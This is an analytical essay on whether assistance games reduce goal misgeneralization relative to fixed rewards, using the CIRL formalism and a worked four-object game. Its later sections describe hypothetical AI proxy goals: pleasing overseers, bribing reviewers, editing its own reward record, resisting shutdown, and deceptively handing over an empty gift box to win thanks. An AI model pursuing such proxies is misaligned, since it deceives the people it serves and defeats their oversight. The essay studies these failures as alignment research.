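# Do assistance games make goal misgeneralization more or less likely than fixed rewards?

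## Fixed rewards, assistance games and goals that generalize wrongly

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results with a number called reward. Over many episodes, each a fresh run of the task, the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to high reward. The designer picks a reward that expresses some goal, but an agent can earn full reward in training while learning to pursue a different one. Inner alignment is the match between the goal a trained system pursues and the objective it was trained on. Goal misgeneralization is a failure of inner alignment in which the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training reward expressed.

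The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization use a fixed reward, meaning one reward function that stays the same in every training episode. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows, and this goal changes from episode to episode. The assistant cannot do well by always pursuing the same object, so one might expect it to learn goal inference, which means estimating what the person wants from what the person does and says, and acting on that estimate. But training also has to instil the goal of serving the person, and other goals might earn nearly the same reward. One of these is pleasing whoever is watching, which an agent trained with nobody around could not have learned. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains agents both ways and compares how often they learn the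 wrong goal, so the evidence on whether assistance games make misgeneralization more or less likely is mostly indirect.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, the agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a randomly generated maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still navigated the maze capably, but it went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, one that earns nearly full reward in training but differs from the intended goal in other settings.

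This can happen even if the cheese isn't always in the corner. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse whose cheese is usually in one corner. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing situation, because pursuing the proxy goal (reaching the corner) loses reward under the intended goal (reaching the cheese). A maze is distinguishing by $C$ if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best reward available under the intended goal. They prove that if such mazes are rare enough, a mouse that always runs to the corner can still count as almost optimal in training.

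Misspecification is a different fault, in which the training reward itself is for the wrong thing. If the designer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, it would run there because it had learned exactly what it was trained to do. A mouse that gets stuck against a wall in an unfamiliar maze has failed to generalize, but this is plain incompetence, because no goal explains its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish what the designers want, the objective they build into training, and the objective that best describes the system's behaviour. Misspecification is a gap between the first two, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the last two.

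Langosco and colleagues judge whether a network "pursues a goal" by comparing two explanations of its path $\tau$ through the environment. Either the path comes from an agent optimizing some reward, or it comes from a device, a policy that optimizes nothing in particular. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, meaning that the agent explanation makes the observed paths more probable. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they provisionally take to mean that a little further tuning would bring out the skill. Their definition concerns behaviour and does not require any representation of a goal inside the network.

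Recent maze experiments suggest that describing agents as having goals is more than a convenience. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested each agent on pairs of objects it had not been trained on. A single score for each object, fitted on some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in the training reward required this consistency. It is harder to predict which preferences an agent will learn. These agents tended to follow the shape of their training object more than its colour, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

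Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Neither condition guarantees failure, since the outcome also depends on which goals the network and training algorithm favour. An assistance game clearly changes which proxies are available, but researchers dispute whether it leaves fewer of them, or ones the agent is less likely to learn.

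### The assistance game

The formal definition needs only a few ingredients. In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, there is a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^H$ for the person and another, $\mathcal{A}^R$, for the assistant, and a set $\Theta$ of possible goals. Each episode begins with a random draw of a starting state and a hidden goal from a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$. The person sees $\theta$; the assistant does not. At step $t$ the person takes action $a_t^H$, the assistant takes action $a_t^R$, both receive the shared reward

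$$R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta),$$

and the environment moves to a new state. The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$ can depend only on $h_t$, the history of states and actions up to that point. The two aim to maximize their expected total reward,

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right],$$

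where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The hidden goal can be anything that encodes the task. For a programming assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, it could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

Training usually requires a human model, a simulated person with whom the assistant practises. Once the designer fixes that model, the game becomes a single-agent problem for the training algorithm. The simulated person becomes part of the environment, and the hidden goal becomes part of the state that the assistant cannot see. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of a single agent acting on incomplete information. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues,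 2014) describes it as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one for each possible goal. The assistant starts each episode in one of them and cannot observe which. The goal stays the same for the whole episode, and every action by the person is evidence about it.

An assistant that reasoned perfectly would keep a probability for each goal, its belief $b_t(\theta)$, and revise it by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions:

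$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta).$$

After observing a person's action, the robot gives more weight to goals that would have made that action more likely. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that at least one optimal pair of policies for the person and the robot depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about the person's goal.

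The update depends on the human model, $\pi_H$, so an assistant with the wrong model will draw wrong conclusions even if its reasoning is sound. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what the person would have done with a different goal. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.52$, a person acting as if alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. An assistant with a uniform prior on $\theta$ between 0 and 1 would then conclude only that $\theta$ exceeds one half, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04 but signal near-indifference, and the assistant's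 best reply is to make 50 of each, worth 50. People who know that an assistant is watching therefore have reason to teach, and an assistant whose human model leaves out teaching will misread them. That error is not yet goal misgeneralization, because the assistant may still be trying to serve the person while being mistaken about what the person wants.

The reduction to a POMDP also shows why an assistance game has no built-in protection against learning the wrong goal. When $\theta$ is counted as part of the state, $R$ is a single unchanging function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the robot as always having the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human; a robot that learns that someone wants coffee should fetch the coffee, not start wanting it. A fixed reward differs in that the goal inside the function never changes between episodes. An assistant misgeneralizes its goal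 if, outside training, it competently pursues something other than the person's goal. The theorems describe the best possible assistant, while training produces a network that scored well but may not be optimal.

The two ideas developed separately. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented a version of the assistance problem in 2007, and Fern and Tadepalli introduced the name "hidden-goal MDP" in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010). These papers treat the person as part of the environment, whereas the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player with an incentive to teach. Researchers named goal misgeneralization and studied it experimentally only in 2022. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on an early extension of assistance games, says that researchers in the field at the time had little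 understanding of how training might yield an agent that optimizes a different reward from the one it was trained on, and that they attributed most such differences to limited capability. It also describes a then-new way of solving these games, which was to train a recurrent neural network, one that carries a memory from step to step, and let it track the belief implicitly. This method introduced a gap between the assistant the theorems describe and the one training produces.

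Proponents of assistance games have not claimed that the formalism prevents goal misgeneralization. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. He said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because existing methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough in very advanced systems. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed human model and lets the person and the assistant both learn over repeated rounds. Its guarantee covers how much reward the pair collects compared with the best joint policies, but not what goals either has learned.

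### Separating variety from hiddenness

In an assistance game, unlike in training on a fixed reward, the goals vary and the agent cannot see them. A fair comparison has to separate the effects of these two differences, so it needs a third arrangement in which the goals vary but the agent knows them.

Suppose the maze holds a piece of cheese, a bell and a ball, all in random places. Under a fixed reward, the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese in every episode, and its policy is $\pi(a \mid s)$. With varied goals stated openly, the target changes between episodes and the mouse receives a label $\theta$ naming it, so its policy is $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$. With varied goals hidden, the mouse gets no label. It shares the maze with a person who wants one of the three objects, and it has to infer which one from the person's actions, so its policy is $\pi(a \mid h_t)$.

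Researchers call the open arrangement goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) found that such agents generalized better in BabyAI, a simulated environment, when feedback in ordinary language replaced or supplemented the goal descriptions. They did not set out to measure whether a failing agent was competently pursuing a different goal. As a possible remedy for that failure, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to Starace (2023), who used written task descriptions to bias an agent towards the intended goal.

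Hiding a goal from an assistant changes the problem it has to solve, even if the goal itself stays the same. Fern and colleagues observe that an assistant that knows the goal has nothing left to infer and faces an ordinary decision problem. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a standard training algorithm easily learned to build known houses in a Minecraft-like world but struggled to help when the plan was hidden.

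If agents trained in assistance games misgeneralized less than agents trained on a fixed reward, the variety of goals in their training might be enough to explain it. A mouse whose target changes every episode gains little from always running to the same corner, whether it reads the target off a label or infers it by watching someone. Only a comparison of hidden and visible goals, over the same range of targets, would show the effect of hiding the goal. Hiding it could well make misgeneralization more likely, because an agent that has to watch a person might learn a goal such as "copy the person" or "keep the person happy". An agent that reads its goal off a label has little occasion to learn such goals, since it doesn't need to attend to a person.

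### True goals and approval

How the training process computes the reward also matters. In a simulation, the designer knows which $\theta$ the program drew and can calculate the reward from it, regardless of how the simulated person judges the result. This is a true-goal reward, which the definition of an assistance game assumes. Designers can't directly observe a real person's $\theta$, so training with real people often relies on an approval reward, computed from their ratings or their choices between two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, uses approval rewards on a large scale.

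An AI system can win a person's approval without serving the person's goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. The report correctly classifies this as misspecification, because the reward depended on convincing the evaluator. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since the assistant's score depends on the true goal and not on the feedback. They are right about which behaviour gets the most reward, but this leaves open what a network will learn if serving the person and pleasing the person happened to get the same reward in every training episode.

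Overseer-pleasing, the goal of making the visible person react with approval whether or not the person's goal is served, can therefore be either misspecification or goal misgeneralization. It is misspecification if the agent was rewarded for approval, and goal misgeneralization if it was rewarded for the true goal but that reward coincided with approval throughout training. Misspecification calls for a better reward, while misgeneralization calls for situations in which approval and the true goal diverge, along with a reward that is correct in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume such a reward but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in exactly these cases.

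It is not always clear whether a failure is goal misgeneralization or the result of a faulty reward. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that learns to want people to click "merge" on its proposed changes, when its designers wanted useful code. For a long time the best way to get the click is to write useful code, but later the assistant finds that bribery works as well. They present this as goal misgeneralization, which fits as long as all the feedback given in training was correct. But that feedback consists of programmers' judgements, and if a bribed programmer's click would also have earned reward, the fault lies at least partly in the reward. The same difficulty arises with a real model, InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style system trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues leave open whether it learned to be informative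 even when that does harm, which would be misgeneralization, or whether the people rating its answers, whose instructions during training put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, preferred answers of that kind.

### A game with four objects

A very small assistance game is enough to make the competing predictions concrete. Four objects stand in a room: one red, one blue, one green and one yellow. At the start of each episode the person comes to want one of them, each with probability 1/4, and the assistant does not know which. The person then takes three steps. Each step goes toward the wanted object with probability 0.7 and toward each of the other three with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps. In the notation above, the human model is

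$$\pi_H(\text{toward } c \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} 0.7 & \text{if } c = \theta \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The assistant watches all three steps and fetches one object. It receives a reward of 1 for the object the person wanted and 0 for any other, regardless of how the person reacts. In the fixed-reward version, the wanted object is red in every episode. In the open version, the wanted colour still varies, and the assistant learns it before choosing.

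## The case that varied human goals teach goal inference

In the fixed-reward version of the four-object game, an assistant that always fetches the red object earns full reward. When the wanted colour varies, that assistant earns 0.25 on average, and one that always fetches another colour does no better. The case for assistance games is that when no single outcome earns a high reward, training should favour an assistant that finds out what the person wants. The best such assistant uses the person's behaviour to infer how likely each goal is and acts on those probabilities, and a capable enough learner should come close to it with practice. It would then have learned to serve whatever goal the person has, rather than to pursue one outcome that was rewarded in training.

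The argument that varied goals lead to less misgeneralization combines points from three sources. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding an assistant according to the person's true goal removes its reason to deceive and gives it a reason to interact with the person to resolve its uncertainty. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training on hidden, varying tasks pushes a learner toward Bayesian inference, though it does not discuss assistants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) lists agents that stay uncertain about their goals among the possible mitigations for goal misgeneralization.

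### What each policy earns

An assistant that fetches whichever object the person last stepped toward earns 0.70, because each step goes toward the wanted object with probability 0.7. This assistant already depends on the person, but it ignores the first two steps. A better one uses all three and fetches the object with the highest probability given what it has seen, which in this game is the object the person stepped toward most often. It is right whenever two or three of the steps were correct, and the probability of that is

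$$3(0.7)^2(0.3) + (0.7)^3 = 0.784.$$

With probability 0.126, the person steps once toward the object they want and once toward each of two others. The assistant then has to guess among three equally likely candidates and is right a third of the time, which adds 0.042 to its probability of choosing correctly. The total is 0.826, and no assistant that sees only these three steps can do better on average.

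| Policy | Person always wants red | Wanted object varies |
|---|---|---|
| Always fetch red | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Fetch the object of the last step | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fetch the most probable object, starting from equal odds | 0.826 | 0.826 |

An assistant that ignores the person's steps earns the most reward when the person always wants red, because paying attention to those steps can only lose reward, but it earns the least when the wanted object varies. Switching from a favourite colour to following the last step gains 0.45, while weighing all three steps gains only another 0.126. Training therefore gives the assistant a much stronger incentive to attend to the person than to reason well about what the person does.

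### Weighing the evidence

Before the person moves, each object has probability 0.25. Suppose the first step goes toward red. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of that step gives $0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.175$ for red and $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ for each of the others. These add up to 0.25, so the new probability of red is

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{one step toward red}) = \frac{0.175}{0.25} = 0.70.$$

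After a second step toward red, the probability of red rises to $0.49 / (0.49 + 3 \times 0.01)$, or about 0.94. If the second step is toward blue instead, red and blue each have a probability of about 0.44.

A short calculation shows why the best policy has to use these probabilities. Let $h$ be the sequence of steps the assistant has seen and $\pi(h)$ the object it fetches in response. Its expected reward is

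$$\sum_\theta p(\theta) \sum_h P(h \mid \theta)\, R(\pi(h); \theta) = \sum_h P(h) \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, R(\pi(h); \theta).$$

On the right-hand side, each sequence of steps has its own term, so the assistant can choose its best response to each one separately. The best response is the object with the highest expected reward under $P(\theta \mid h)$, the probability of each goal given the steps. Since the correct object earns 1 and the others earn 0, this is the most probable object. In longer games, the assistant's actions also affect what it finds out later, so the best choice may be to wait or ask.

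When mistakes lose points, the assistant needs to estimate how likely its best guess is to be right, as well as which object that is. Suppose fetching the wrong object loses a point and fetching nothing scores zero. The assistant should then fetch an object only if the probability that it is the right one is above one half. After a three-way split, each leading candidate has a probability of only 0.32, so the assistant should fetch nothing. Using this threshold averages 0.70, compared with 0.652 for always fetching the best guess and 0.40 for following the last step.

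This argument doesn't require the assistant to represent probabilities internally. A network that counted the steps toward each object and had learned the right response to each count would get the same reward. The argument is about how the best assistant behaves in training, and several internal mechanisms could produce that behaviour.

### How training could produce inference

The assistant can learn to follow Bayes' rule without anyone programming it in. In about 84% of the training episodes where the person steps twice toward red and once toward blue, the person wants red. An algorithm that reinforces whatever earned reward after those steps will come to favour red. Because repeated sampling replaces explicit calculation, Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

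They study memory-based meta-learning, in which a network trains on many tasks from one family and learns to adapt to each new task through its memory, without further changes to its weights. They observe that an agent trained on a single maze learns the solution to that maze, while an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general strategy for exploring. The network never receives the parameter $\theta$ that distinguishes one task from another, so it can improve its score only by using what it has experienced so far in the episode. If the network can represent the best strategy and training finds it, the network will behave like a Bayesian reasoner, and its memory will hold a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to later choices. In the four-object game, the number of steps toward each object is enough, and the order of the steps doesn't matter.

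In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and must balance trying both against playing the one that looks better. The tasks were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour, which earns the most on average given how the tasks vary. They drew new parameters for every 20-step episode and trained ten recurrent networks on each kind of task. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agent.

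They also compared the internal states of the networks and the optimal agent, which matched less closely than their behaviour. The optimal agent could reproduce the networks' outputs accurately, but the networks could not always reproduce the optimal agent's. The researchers suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For example, a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, even though both lead to the same prediction about the next toss.

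Newer tests extend this to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on sequences of coin tosses in which the chance of heads was always 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with every possible bias. On coins with those two biases, the first transformer had an advantage of 2.293 bits across 256 predictions. This was almost the same as the 2.290-bit advantage that an ideal Bayesian predictor gains from knowing that only those two biases are possible.

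In another experiment, harder inference took larger networks and more training. Each symbol stood for a pair of independent variables, and the code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. Feder and Urbanke measured how many more bits per symbol each predictor lost than one given the exact source. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers lost about 0.14 bits, slightly more than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the paired structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040, close to the 0.038 of a Bayesian predictor that assumed such a structure. This fits the claim that a strong enough learner will approach the optimal policy, but it also shows that a weaker one can learn a cruder policy.

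Matching the right answer does not prove that a network reaches it by Bayesian inference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that for natural language the correct probabilities are unknown, so researchers cannot tell Bayesian computation from a learned rule of thumb. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) identifies an internal mechanism that implements Bayesian inference on one small task, but warns that the results do not transfer directly to large models.

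Agents find it harder to learn to seek information than to use information they are given. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) includes a task with eleven options. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh never gives more than 1, but the size of its reward identifies the best option. For example, a reward of 0.3 means that option three is best. The optimal agent gives up some reward to find this out, much as a good assistant might spend time asking a question. Ordinary memory-based agents struggled with tasks that required seeking information in this way. Agents with an extra module that learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards found the optimal policy.

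A standard learning algorithm can fail at an assistance game even when the person gives plenty of evidence about their goal. In the Minecraft-like world of Laidlaw and colleagues, a correctly placed block earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. The standard algorithm, PPO, learned to build little or nothing. The researchers attribute this to early training, when most of the assistant's building actions were wrong, so it mostly learned to stop building. The four-object game with a penalty has the same problem. An assistant that fetches objects at random averages −0.5, so it can greatly improve its score by fetching nothing, long before it learns to infer the goal from the person's steps. Ortega and colleagues themselves call it a very strong assumption that training finds the best strategy.

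### Outside the training distribution

Goal misgeneralization appears in situations unlike those in training, and the theory is much less informative about them. Ortega and colleagues note that when a network receives a combination of input and memory that did not occur in training, its behavior depends on how it happens to generalize. Mikulik and colleagues show examples in which networks trained on 20-step episodes still performed well over 30 steps, but this is a mild change because the task stayed the same.

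Feder and Urbanke made a more disruptive change. They trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of variables under one fixed code, then shuffled the symbols at test time without signaling the change. An ideal Bayesian predictor that considers only explanations consistent with the original code never fully recovers, however long the sequence. In one version of the test, they calculated that this predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer was losing 2.309 bits per symbol, so it had learned the ideal predictor's assumptions as well as its ability to predict.

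An assistant could carry over its assumptions about people in the same way. If everyone in training wanted one of four objects, it would conclude that a visitor who wants a fifth object wants one of the four. It could also be too confident. Suppose real people step toward the object they want with probability 0.4 and toward each of the others with probability 0.2. After two steps toward red, the assistant would put the probability of red at 0.94, when the correct figure is 0.57. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general weakness that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain to be. The paper proposes changes to training that make agents behave differently when they recognize they lack knowledge.

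An assistant that made these mistakes might still be trying to serve the person, but the meta-learning experiments provide little evidence either way because they involve no person. The network learns to estimate a hidden quantity, such as a coin's bias or a slot machine's payout, because its score depends on that quantity. By analogy, an assistant should learn to estimate a person's goal if its reward depends on that goal. But it could use the same estimate to pursue a proxy goal, such as pleasing its overseer, that earned the same reward throughout training.

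### Learning from corrections

A mistaken estimate does less harm if the person can correct it. Suppose the assistant in the four-object game has seen two steps toward red, gives red a probability of 0.94, and reaches for it. The person says "no". If the assistant expects people to say this 90% of the time when it is reaching for the wrong object and 5% of the time when it is reaching for the right one, the probability of red falls to

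$$\frac{0.942 \times 0.05}{0.942 \times 0.05 + 0.058 \times 0.90} \approx 0.48.$$

After a second "no" it is about 0.05. An agent that has learned only to pursue red objects may receive the same "no", but it has no reason to change course, because the objection isn't evidence about whether the object is red. At most, the agent learns that the person may get in the way. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an assistant that responded helpfully. It had built the walls of a house too high, and when the person broke one extra block, it removed the others.

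Deferring to the person can also maximize expected reward. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said this requires that the assistant be uncertain how good its action is and that the person's behaviour carry information about that. Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant first proposes the action to a person who knows its value and blocks it when it is bad, the average rises to 0.6. But if the person makes the wrong call with probability $\varepsilon$, the proposal is worth $0.6 - \varepsilon$, so when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.4, the assistant expects to do better by acting without asking.

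The blog post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines how well this deference survives small changes to the model. CIRL is an older name for assistance games, and corrigibility here means letting the person switch the assistant off. In a game of 100 rounds, an assistant that hears "shut off" in the first round may conclude only that its proposed action was bad, and stay on in case the person likes another. Giving the person a separate "wait" signal solves that problem, because "shut off" then means that no other action is worth trying either. The post notes that assistants that don't shut off when told usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. If so, even an imperfect assistant of this kind would be safer than an agent with a fixed wrong goal.

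All of this depends on the assistant's model of the person. If the model implies that people are as likely to say "no" to the right object as to the wrong one, the probability of red stays at 0.94 however often they say it. If the assistant gives the true goal a probability of zero from the start, no correction can raise it. A commenter on the post says the main threats to correction are errors in the human model and in the prior over goals. Hadfield-Menell described simulations in which a robot received instructions over several rounds but could not observe some of the features the person cared about. When enough of these features were missing, the robot could disobey in the first round and end up "confidently wrong". Irrelevant extra features did little harm because the robot eventually learned to ignore them.

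The same commenter says assistance games allow one level of correction, since people can change the assistant's beliefs about its objective, which is more than a fixed objective allows. But people cannot change how the assistant interprets corrections this way, or replace a proxy goal that uses those beliefs. A trained network must also have learned to treat a correction as evidence. In the four-object game as originally defined, the person takes three steps and never reacts before the assistant fetches something. A network could therefore reach the maximum score of 0.826 without ever encountering the word "no", and its response the first time someone said it would depend entirely on how it generalized.

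## The case that "help the human" is learned as a proxy

An assistant that scores 0.826 in the four-object game must have learned to work out what the person wants, but the score does not show what goal it uses that knowledge to pursue.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem soon after Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* introduced assistance games to a general audience in 2019. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, had argued that a superintelligent system need not pursue a goal. Byrnes replied in the comments that papers on assistance games seem to describe a system that does pursue one, which is that the human gets what they want. Such a system would have good reasons to behave well, for instance by leaving its off-switch alone. But he asked how anyone could make sure that the system had this goal and not a proxy that diverges from it in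 unfamiliar situations.

Rohin Shah, who was later lead author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, called this a reasonable critique. He tied it to Russell's principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. He wrote that what the system learns depends on how it translates behaviour into beliefs about preferences. If the translation is inaccurate, which he thought quite likely, the system will learn some other goal, and the result could be catastrophic.

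His answer covers only part of Byrnes's question, which also applies to an assistant that correctly infers what the person wants but pursues something else. In a later comment, Byrnes compared a system that learns which foods its overseer likes in order to help her with a system that learns how a racecar's engine responds to different fuels in order to make the car faster. They seemed much alike to him, except that helping the overseer doesn't appear to create dangerous subgoals, and Shah broadly agreed. But a mechanic who wanted the car to lose would run the same tests on the engine. An assistant could likewise study a person carefully for many different purposes, so its skill at inferring her goals is weak evidence that its own goal is the right one.

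### What the objective leaves open

Shah later argued more generally that training a large network amounts to searching over programs for one that scores well, and that the intelligent thing is the program the search finds. To get the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and reduce the uncertainty by watching them. But designers don't write the program; they only constrain what it does on the inputs it meets in training. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason as an assistance game requires.

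In the four-object game, training covers the 64 possible sequences of three steps. It doesn't constrain what the assistant does after a fourth step or when a second person walks in, so two assistants could act identically on all 64 sequences and differently in either of those situations.

The argument applies equally to fixed rewards. The maze-running mouse could have learned "reach the cheese" or "reach the corner", and both goals would have earned the same reward in training. So Shah's point is no reason to think assistance games are worse. It means that the choice of objective determines little by itself, and that the outcome also depends on which situations training contains and which programs a network tends to find. Shah is otherwise favorable toward assistance games, which he has called "math poetry about what we want". He said he would be excited to work on them if advanced AI seemed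 likely to come from explicit planning or search algorithms, where engineers could build in the uncertainty.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has criticized assistance games on different grounds. In his view, specifying a rule for updating beliefs that ends at a good goal is just the old problem of specifying a good goal in another form, and the uncertainty is a "red herring". The four-object game shows what he means. Suppose a person wants the red object, but the blue one stands beside the door they keep using. Of their first 100 steps, 40 go toward blue, 30 toward red and 15 toward each of the others. Under the assistant's human model, every extra step toward blue multiplies the odds of blue over red by seven. After 100 steps the odds are

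$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.1}\right)^{40-30} = 7^{10} \approx 280 \text{ million to one}$$

in favour of the wrong object. The assistant began with an open mind, but the designer's choice of human model had already determined where it would end up.

A related complaint is that an assistant that has learned all it can about people will in effect be optimizing a fixed reward. Shah sees no harm in this. He argues that people distrust fixed rewards because they expect designers to leave things out, and an assistant would take the time to find those things out. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them on a single question would use only a millionth of its time. The delay would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed. This argument holds only if the assistant's model of humans is sound, since a thousand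 years of watching someone use the door would make the assistant in the example more certain of blue. Shah accepts that a slightly wrong model might be enough to cause disaster, but he expects a realistic one to draw on what people say as well as what they do.

Ngo's criticism concerns specification, so it doesn't predict that a trained assistant will misgeneralize. But it does weaken the argument that uncertainty about goals protects an assistant from pursuing the wrong one, because an assistant that seeks approval is uncertain too, about what will earn approval.

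### Proxies that varied goals leave in place

Varying which object the person wants from episode to episode rules out "fetch red" but does much less to rule out proxy goals that change along with the person's goal. At least five such proxies could earn high reward in an assistance game.

| Proxy goal | Why it earns reward in training | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Please the visible person | The person sees the result and approves when it is right | The person cannot see the fault in a repair |
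| Copy or follow the partner | A competent partner heads for the right thing | The partner walks to a cupboard that the assistant knows is empty |
| Serve whoever gives instructions | Only one person ever gives them | A visitor asks for the owner's keys |
| Satisfy the simulated person's habits | Simulated people always show their goals in the same way | A real person lingers beside something they dislike |
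| Maximize the recorded score | The record always matches the reward | The assistant gains access to the record and can edit it |

Following the partner's last step earns 0.70 in the four-object game, well short of 0.826, so training discourages it. If the partner stepped the right way 99% of the time, following would earn 0.99 and training would have almost nothing left to correct. Training is therefore more likely to produce the goal "follow the partner" when the designer builds a very competent human model than when the model is clumsy.

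The failure involving habits could also be a misreading. The assistant had the right goal if it brings what the person wants once it understands their explanation. If it understands but still acts on the person's lingering, it has learned to serve the habit.

Four of the five proxies need a person in the environment, so an agent trained alone on a fixed reward could not have learned them. This difference comes from the person's presence, not from the variety of goals. A fixed-reward agent could also learn to seek cheers if it trained beside a person who cheered whenever it reached the cheese. However, heading for cheese would be easier to learn, because it earns full reward without any attention to the person. Varied, hidden goals remove that easier option.

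### An assistant that seeks thanks

Overseer-pleasing can match the intended goal exactly. Suppose that after each episode of the four-object game the person always sees what the assistant has fetched, thanks it for the right object and says nothing about a wrong one. The reward still depends only on whether the object was right. Let $T$ be 1 if the person gives thanks and 0 otherwise. Then $T = R$ in every training episode, and for any sequence of steps $h$ and any object $c$,

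$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid h, \text{fetch } c] = P(\theta = c \mid h) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, \text{fetch } c].$$

An assistant that seeks thanks should therefore fetch the most probable object, just as an assistant that serves the person should, and both earn 0.826. More training of the same kind cannot favor one over the other, because both get the same reward in every episode. The argument that varied goals teach goal inference also applies to the thanks-seeker, since it has to work out what the person wants too.

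Suppose the assistant can also give the person an empty gift-wrapped box, which never appeared in training, and the person gives thanks with probability 0.9 before opening it. An assistant that serves the person has no reason to give the box. The thanks-seeker compares 0.9 with its chance of being thanked for an honest guess, which depends on the three steps it has watched.

- If all three went toward the same object, that object is right with probability 0.99, and the assistant fetches it.
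- If two went toward one object and the third toward another, the best guess is right with probability 0.84, so the assistant hands over the box.
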